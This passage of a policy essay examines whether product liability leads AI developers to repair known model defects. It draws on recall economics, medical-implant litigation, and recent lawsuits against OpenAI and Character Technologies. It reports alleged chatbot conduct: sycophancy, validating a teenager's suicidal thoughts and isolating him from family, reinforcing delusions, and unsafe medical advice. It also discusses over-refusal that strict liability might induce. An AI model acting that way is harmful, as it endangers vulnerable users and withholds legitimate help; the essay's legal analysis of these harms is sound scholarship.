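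A manufacturer's incentive to recall a product also depends on what it owes people who ignore the recall. Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, finds that a firm may recall too seldom, or pay too little towards the cost of returning a product, if its liability is the same whether or not it recalls. Ending its liability after a recall makes more customers return the product. But the extra returns can discourage recalls, presumably because each return costs the firm money, so the effect on the number of recalls is uncertain. Ignored recalls are a more serious problem for released weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can shut down a hosted model's old version.

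### When a recall invites lawsuits

People who have already been hurt also learn from a recall whom to sue. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) reports that nobody had sued over the cholesterol drug Baycol before its recall, and close to 15,000 people sued within a year afterwards. Merck kept selling its painkiller Vioxx, with new warnings, while evidence linking it to heart attacks accumulated. It withdrew the drug in 2004, and thousands of lawsuits followed.

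A patient who received a thousandfold overdose may blame the nurse. A recall notice would show her that the model had made the same mistake hundreds of times. Write *A* for the harm already done, *F* for the future harm that a recall would prevent, *p* for the share the developer pays for if it stays silent, and *r* for the share of past harm it pays for after a recall. Even if the repair is free, the developer saves money only when

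*p* × *F* > (*r* − *p*) × *A*.

If a recall raises the share of harm the developer pays for from 10 to 30 percent, recalling saves it money only if future harm would be more than twice past harm. A developer that finds the dose error after a month can easily meet this condition. One that finds it after two years, with $100 million of harm already done, meets it only if it expects the model to stay in use for more than four more years. Doubling the damages doubles what the developer would pay with or without a recall, so it never makes a losing recall profitable. Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier liability can keep dangerous products on the market longer. He would reduce liability after a recall, for instance through rules on evidence.

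His draft assumes that a court cannot verify what the manufacturer knew early on. If a claimant can obtain the developer's test results, staying silent about a defect is riskier than in his model, because a jury may add punitive damages for every injury that occurs after the developer found the defect. Reynolds's study of car recalls also found that lawsuits sometimes exposed defects that companies had not disclosed.

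Neither Spier nor Ben-Shahar measured how often real companies repair known defects. Rupp and Taylor's study of car recalls, which Spier cites, comes closer. Manufacturers started about 80 percent of recalls and tended to start the cheaper ones, while the government tended to start the larger ones. This suggests that companies readily repair defects when the repair is cheap, but the study does not separate the effect of liability from that of the recall statute.

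### Whether market pressure could replace liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell question whether product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. A company that sells dangerous goods loses customers, and regulators may penalise it. Many victims already have insurance. Legal and administrative costs come to roughly a dollar for every dollar victims receive through lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell also cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no clear effect of liability on safety.

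John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence was too thin to support such broad doubt. They also argued that the law lets injured people hold a company to account, and that this matters even if the law prevents no accidents. Polinsky and Shavell answered that scepticism was still justified because supporters of product liability had not shown that its benefits exceeded its considerable costs.

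Market pressure works only when customers can see the danger. It worked quickly on the flattering version of GPT-4o because users noticed the change within days, but it would not work on an error that each integrator sees once every two years. No American regulator approves foundation models or orders their recall, so the argument that regulation makes liability less necessary is also weak here. Theoretical work reviewed in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) finds that liability is more useful when buyers underestimate or cannot observe a risk, or when intense competition gives companies less reason to protect their reputations.

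Publicity can make companies improve their products. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that press coverage of CT scanner accidents led the industry to develop more features that reduce radiation. But publicity can also hurt a company that admits a problem. Spier cites a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that recalls of cars and drugs reduced companies' market value by much more than the recalls cost. Other researchers have criticised that study. If investors react to the announcement rather than the defect, a company that can hide the defect has a reason to do so.

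Lawsuits can also produce the information that market pressure depends on. Ramakrishnan cites legal scholars who argue that negligence cases are especially useful for this because claimants have to investigate how the company behaved. He adds that the early lawsuits against OpenAI contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing, and thinks the prospect of punitive damages would encourage claimants to investigate even if the law made fault easier to prove.

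### When suppliers left the implant market

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022) examines a case in which suppliers responded to lawsuits by leaving a market. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic, in 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

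People with silicone breast implants sued suppliers at about the same time. In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers that stayed often demanded indemnities and proof of insurance. Some manufacturers even refused to sell computer chips for implants, according to a vice president of the device maker Medtronic quoted in Galasso and Luo's appendix.

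Galasso and Luo used patents to measure how this affected new technology. They sorted 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into the patent office's narrow technical categories. Implant categories were those in which at least 80 percent of the patents concerned implants, and the other categories served as the comparison group. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might themselves have reduced demand.

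The figures in their 2019 draft imply a fall of 36 percent. After 1990 the average comparison category had 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously averaged 0.52 fewer, so without the lawsuits they would have had about 1.54. They had about 0.56 fewer than that. Alternative versions of this comparison in the published paper's appendix give falls of 0.43 to 0.61 patents per category.

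Implant makers might also have cut back because they feared lawsuits themselves or because patients had lost confidence in implants. To separate these explanations from the shortage of materials, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced similar American law and demand but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which supports the view that the shortage was an important cause.

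The suppliers' own patents on plastics did not fall. In the economists' model, a supplier sells the same input to a small, risky market and a much larger, safe one. Buyers in the risky market are willing to pay between 0 and 1 for a unit, in equal proportions, after their own development costs. If each unit sold there brings the supplier an expected liability of *l*, its best price is

(1 + *l*) / 2.

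Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half the buyers purchase. When liability *l* is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and only 30 percent of buyers purchase. Once *l* exceeds 1, no price is profitable and the supplier stops selling to implant makers. Its sales to the larger market still pay for its research, so only the implant makers' innovation suffers.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since other things also changed over those years. They estimate that the missing devices would have provided at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits, but they did not weigh this loss against any benefit from fewer failed implants.

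The study provides little evidence about whether liability makes a supplier repair a known defect. DuPont won all its trials, and the harm came from the implant Vitek had made with DuPont's plastic. DuPont could not repair that implant, so leaving the market was one of the few ways it could reduce its risk.

### Whether a developer would refuse clinics

Galasso and Luo think a similar withdrawal could happen in AI, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on it are small. If an integrator went bankrupt after an overdose, the developer would be the obvious company for patients to sue, as DuPont was after Vitek went bankrupt. DuPont had told buyers for decades that its materials were not made for medical use. OpenAI similarly states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but DuPont's experience suggests that such a statement may not prevent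 lawsuits.

The developer in the dose example would do better to charge 40 cents more per dosage question than to leave the market. The increase would pay for the $20 million repair, and clinics that value an answer at $20 would probably accept it. DuPont found it harder to charge implant makers a special price because they could buy the same material through wholesalers. A developer that hosts its model can set different prices and conditions for medical customers, but it has to be able to estimate its liability, and competitors that leave the error in place could undercut it. A developer that has released its weights cannot raise the price or refuse the customer.

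Refusing clinics can be a good outcome, because liability should push a developer out of the dosing market if it cannot make its model safe enough. The danger is that the developer also refuses integrators whose apps check every unit, because reviewing each app costs more than the sales are worth.

Lawmakers who wanted to prevent such refusals could copy the 1998 Act, but it would suit the dose error poorly. A developer usually takes no part in designing the integrator's app, so an exemption based only on that would protect the company best able to correct the error. The exemption would have to exclude defects in the foundation model itself, which would make it similar to the existing rule for component suppliers.

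### Research spending and new products

Lawsuits against companies over their own products seem to have milder effects. In their later study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. According to their summary, the data include 37 groups of federal lawsuits against 16 of the companies, covering 215,483 individual cases. The lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, during which the defendants slowed their introduction of new products in the affected categories by about 40 percent. Other companies in those categories slowed down less. Introductions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device. The companies patented as much as before.

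To check whether lawsuits caused firms to introduce fewer new products, Galasso and Luo used a database of device failures that the FDA had kept from the public between 1999 and 2019. Lawsuits were less likely where the failure reports were hidden, and they used this variation to confirm the link. The difference in lawsuits also suggests that a public register of model failures would lead to more claims against developers.

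The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were associated with fewer deaths and injuries than earlier ones. Of the findings here, this is the closest to evidence that liability leads to repairs, but it concerns new devices, not the ones already in patients' bodies. A slowdown in new products can even delay a repair if the new product is the safer version. With a hosted model, releasing a new version can also repair the existing product, because the corrected model can replace the faulty one in every app.

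Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent a larger share of their revenue on research. Galasso and Luo explain that liability makes research on new products more expensive but also rewards research that makes products safer. The correlation does not prove that liability caused the research, because a company with novel and risky products may face more liability and also need more research. It also does not show what the companies were researching.

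Holding customers liable can also lead firms to make safer products. Galasso and Luo (2017) studied state laws that limited damages against doctors and other healthcare providers in *Tort Reform and Innovation*. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, limits on damages for losses such as pain and suffering reduced patents on medical instruments by about 14 percent. A likely reason is that doctors who face larger claims buy more equipment that prevents injuries. Similarly, a clinic that expects to pay for overdoses has a reason to choose an app with a unit check, which gives the integrator a reason to demand a better model. The clinic must be able to tell which apps are safer for this to work.

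### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it less incentive to prevent very large harms. The dose error would not bankrupt a leading developer, but a known weakness to prompt injection might if attackers used it against a power grid. Ramakrishnan argues that in such cases negligence gives better incentives than strict liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm if the developer takes no precautions. The developer can choose between three safety regimes.

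The table adds the cost of each regime to the developer's expected loss from claims, which cannot exceed its $5 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing in claims.

| Safety regime | Chance of the harm | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced regime is enough | Negligence, if only the comprehensive regime is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
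| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a self-interested developer chooses the basic regime because it would lose the same $5 billion no matter how much harm it caused. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced regime if a court would accept that as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence the company's lawyers can argue for precautions as protection against bankruptcy, which they could not do under strict liability.

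Negligence also has limits here. Counting all the harm, the comprehensive regime is the best, with a total expected cost of $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one. But if a court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would go back to the basic one, because no liability rule could make it worth spending $200 million on precautions when the developer's expected loss without any is only $100 million. This strengthens the case for the outside checks on developers that Ramakrishnan wants.

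### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes addressing the same problem with punitive damages. Courts would award them after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, even if nobody behaved recklessly, so that the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer under the basic regime leaves an expected $1.95 billion of harm uncompensated. If the same weakness had a 50 percent chance of first causing a small accident, punitive damages of $3.9 billion for that accident would cover the expected shortfall.

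Such an award would be hard to obtain. If the small accident caused $10 million of harm, the punitive damages would be 390 times the compensation, far beyond what the Supreme Court normally allows. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. A developer that expected to pay billions for a near miss would also have a strong reason to conceal it.

Weil's broader case for strict liability is that courts applying negligence law consider whether a company took enough precautions, not whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. In the standard example, a truck driver takes a longer route because it is prettier. He is not negligent if he drives carefully, but every extra mile endangers pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would take the longer route only if the view was worth the added risk. Weil thinks releasing a model with dangers nobody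 can yet prevent is a similar choice. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find a release careless, and that society tolerates scenic drives much more readily than the release of a dangerous model.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability is that a developer would pay for a model's harms without receiving all of its benefits. A model that explains a software flaw can help one user repair it and another exploit it. A strictly liable developer might block the explanation for both. Weil would subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by refusing to explain the flaw. A subsidy for each useful answer would be too complicated to run.

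This objection hardly applies to the dose error, since nobody benefits from a wrong unit. It applies more to a general assistant that invents facts, because making the model more cautious also removes useful answers. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that carefully limited strict liability for obvious malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, though he would rather let juries infer negligence from the malfunction.

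The choice of rule matters more when a model endorses delusions, because there may be no known way to fix that reliably. Under strict liability, the developer may have to pay for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution. It therefore has a reason to look for a better training method or to withdraw the model from the users most at risk. Under negligence, it can avoid paying by persuading a jury that its existing precautions were reasonable.

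## What AI developers changed after being sued

Lawsuits over deaths linked to AI chatbots began to attract wide attention in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google. Dozens more followed, most of them against OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Character Technologies have since changed their products. These cases are the most direct evidence so far on whether liability leads AI developers to fix known defects. They are hard to interpret because legislators, regulators and journalists were pressuring the same companies at the same time. Almost all of them also concern a company's own app rather than an integrator's.

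### From *Raine* to 33 coordinated cases

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). If that is right, they can point to the copyright block as an example of a safer design.

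OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025 it cited its safety tests and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could treat those messages as proof that the safeguard worked, or that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The claimants allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). Proof that those warnings existed would be evidence of actual knowledge, which matters most for punitive damages.

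The seven claimants asked the California courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. Their petition alleges several defects: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Sycophancy and humanlike mannerisms come at least partly from the model, so they could appear in any integrator's product. The memory is a feature of the ChatGPT app, so integrators do not get it just by using the model.

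In Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February to bring together 12 cases, including the Raines'. OpenAI had supported the petition and the Raines had opposed it. By 1 December, another judge, Ethan Schulman, had 33 cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims but not necessarily the negligence claims.

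One case concerns harm to someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt a related case until the state courts had finished. One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew of, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal). Internal documents about suicidal users might therefore not prove that OpenAI knew of a danger to users' relatives.

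Two lawsuits over medical advice are more like the dose example. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Both cases are at an early stage and concern OpenAI's own app.

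### When the company knew about a particular user

Some claimants rely on OpenAI's knowledge of one dangerous user rather than of a failure mode. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families filed seven lawsuits in April, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but had not told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). The families' law firm, Edelson PC, says that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports another 30 complaints in September.

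OpenAI changed its policy on contacting the police before any of these lawsuits reached the federal court. In late February it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the shooter's account under the new rules. Public anger and government pressure explain that change better than the later lawsuits do, though OpenAI may have expected to be sued.

In another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

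Courts can also order a narrow remedy quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order may protect her, but it does not change the model or the app.

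### Lawsuits by state governments

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing of its dangers, including that it could encourage suicide and aid mass shooters. For example, the state objects to advertisements that promote ChatGPT for complex tasks without disclosing that it can invent facts. Florida claims deceptive trade practices, public nuisance, negligence and violations of product liability law. It wants penalties and changes to OpenAI's conduct, including limits on collecting data from children under 13 (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)).

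Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims of safety as the states' main charge. The states are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

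OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. In October, all nine states' cases were still at an early stage.

A deception claim concerns what a company told the public, so a state generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which makes the claim easier to win than the Raines'. But a company can stop deceiving people by changing its advertising without changing the model, so the orders the states win may matter more than the penalties.

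California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety (California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The case concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it provides little evidence about whether liability makes a developer repair a chatbot.

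### What the two companies changed

The table lists the main safety changes, with events that might have prompted them.

| Date | Change | Shortly before | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character Technologies adds crisis messages and time notices, and makes its models stricter for minors | Garcia sues | Its app and models |
| December 2024 | Character Technologies announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue | Its app and models |
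| August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | Press reports of delusions | ChatGPT |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raines sue; a federal inquiry begins | ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports that it has retrained GPT-5 to respond better to distress | The same, and a new California law | The model |
| November 2025 | Character Technologies ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More lawsuits; the federal inquiry | Its app |
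| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating which users are under 18 | The California law takes effect | ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sues | ChatGPT |

Most of OpenAI's changes apply only to ChatGPT. Its parental controls let a parent link accounts, set hours when a teenager can't use the app, and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's hosted model would have to build its own controls. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. This helps ChatGPT users but doesn't fix the model that would otherwise have answered.

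The October 2025 change went further, because OpenAI altered the model itself. It said the new version of GPT-5 fell short of its standards 65 to 80 percent less often in several kinds of mental health conversation. It also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 490,000 people if ChatGPT had the 700 million weekly users cited in the California petition. The estimate does not mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue now that it could not foresee such users. OpenAI published the number while families were suing it, which is not what one would expect from Wagner's argument about ignorance.

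A repaired model does not reach every user, because integrators can stay on older versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the early lawsuits, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but integrators can use its last two main versions until January 2027. If those versions share the alleged defect, other firms' products could contain it for almost a year longer than ChatGPT did.

The distinction matters less for Character Technologies, since people used its models mainly through its own app. The company ended open-ended chat for minors, which removed the danger for users it correctly identified as minors without requiring it to work out how to make the model safe.

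The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, raises doubts about how well OpenAI's changes worked. His father alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. He also alleges that in April ChatGPT agreed to schedule posts to appear after his son's death. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls, retrained GPT-5, begun estimating users' ages and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. One alleged failure does not show how often the new safeguards fail. To judge whether a change worked, a regulator would need the failure rate before and after it, as with Waymo's software recalls.

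### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The timing suggests the lawsuits had some effect. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024. Eight months later, within a day of his mother's lawsuit, Character Technologies announced its first package of changes. It announced its separate model for teenagers three days after the Texas families sued. OpenAI published a post on its planned safeguards, including parental controls, on the day the Raines sued.

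But neither company could have developed these measures in a day. Character Technologies said it had been investing in safety for the previous six months. OpenAI had already admitted on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the *Raine* lawsuit, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. OpenAI said in its later post that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but recent cases had persuaded it to do so sooner. The lawsuit may therefore have sped up OpenAI's announcement without being the reason for the work.

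Regulators were also pressuring AI companies. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harming children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies. When Character Technologies announced the end of open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. This is only weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't influence the decision, because a company has good reason not to credit the people suing it.

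New laws explain some changes better than others. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks. OpenAI had already introduced break reminders and parental controls by then, though it could anticipate the law. The law also lets injured people sue, so its effect comes partly from liability. It applies to whoever offers the chatbot to the public, which may be an integrator. The integrator must then manage the model's failures, but the law does not require the developer to fix them.

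Companies that did not face such lawsuits offer a rough comparison. Anthropic did not face a comparable series of suicide claims, but in December 2025 it described software that detects signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with its Claude chatbot and directs users to help. Publicity or professional standards could explain this, but so could fear of being sued next. The comparison cannot measure the full effect of liability, because liability can also influence companies that have not been sued.

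The type of change is better evidence of why the companies acted than the date. The early lawsuits concerned teenagers using two well-known apps, and both companies concentrated on protecting teenagers in those apps, as one would expect if they were responding to the claims or the publicity around them. These protections were also the quickest option, since a company can add parental controls without solving the harder problem of training a model never to encourage a delusion.

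The lawsuits did not stop the companies from adding safeguards. Under *Ault*, the Raines may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence for their strict liability claim in California. OpenAI introduced them anyway, as Justice Mosk predicted a mass producer would. With hundreds of millions of users and nationwide press coverage, it had much more to lose from further injuries than from giving plaintiffs one more piece of evidence.

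### What the social media cases suggest

Litigation over social media is several years ahead of litigation over chatbots. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, which owns Instagram, over harm to young users. In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' accounts private by default and restricted who could contact them. No court had ordered this, and Congress was considering a law on children's online safety at the time, so the effect of the lawsuits is as hard to isolate as it is with chatbots.

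Juries then ruled against the companies in two trials in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta, a figure that *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) treats as a warning to AI companies. In Los Angeles, jurors found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn of their dangers. They awarded a young woman $6 million. Neither jury's award required a change to the products. The $6 million was small for companies of that size, but many other claimants were waiting, and the verdict helped both sides estimate what those claims were worth.

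In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general for $942 million. A settlement can include promises to change a product's design, which a jury cannot order when it awards damages. The states suing OpenAI use many of the same arguments, so they may seek a similar deal. The terms of that deal would matter to integrators. A promise to test each model for sycophancy before release could protect users of both ChatGPT and a companion app built on the same model, but a promise to verify ages in ChatGPT would not protect the app's users.

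In the social media cases, almost three years passed between the states' first lawsuits and the settlement. If OpenAI's cases took as long, the states would settle in the summer of 2029, and the models their complaints describe would probably have been retired long before. More test trials are due in California, where the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Chatbot companies will probably also argue that something other than their product caused the harm, especially when a user was already ill.

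### Harms in other firms' products

The claimants in these cases used ChatGPT or Character.AI, or were harmed by someone who did. None of the cases concerns an independent integrator's product built on OpenAI's hosted model. Microsoft is a defendant in the Adams case, but the estate's complaint is about ChatGPT. Harms from integrators' products may be rare or just harder to trace.

The Habibs could read their son's conversations and knew which company had made the chatbot. A patient injured by the dose error would not have seen the app's answer, and the record of it would belong to the clinic or the integrator, which may have deleted it. The overdose would look like a nurse's mistake. If she found out about the app, she would see the integrator's name on it, and the integrator might settle without naming the developer.

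These obstacles multiply. Suppose half of injured patients learn that an app supplied the dose, half of those obtain a record of the answer, and 40 percent of those identify the developer and win full compensation. The share of harm that leads to paid claims is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1,

the tenth at which the developer leaves the error in place. If the same error occurred in the developer's own app, and every patient had the transcript, the share would be 0.4. Expected claims would then equal the $20 million cost of the repair.
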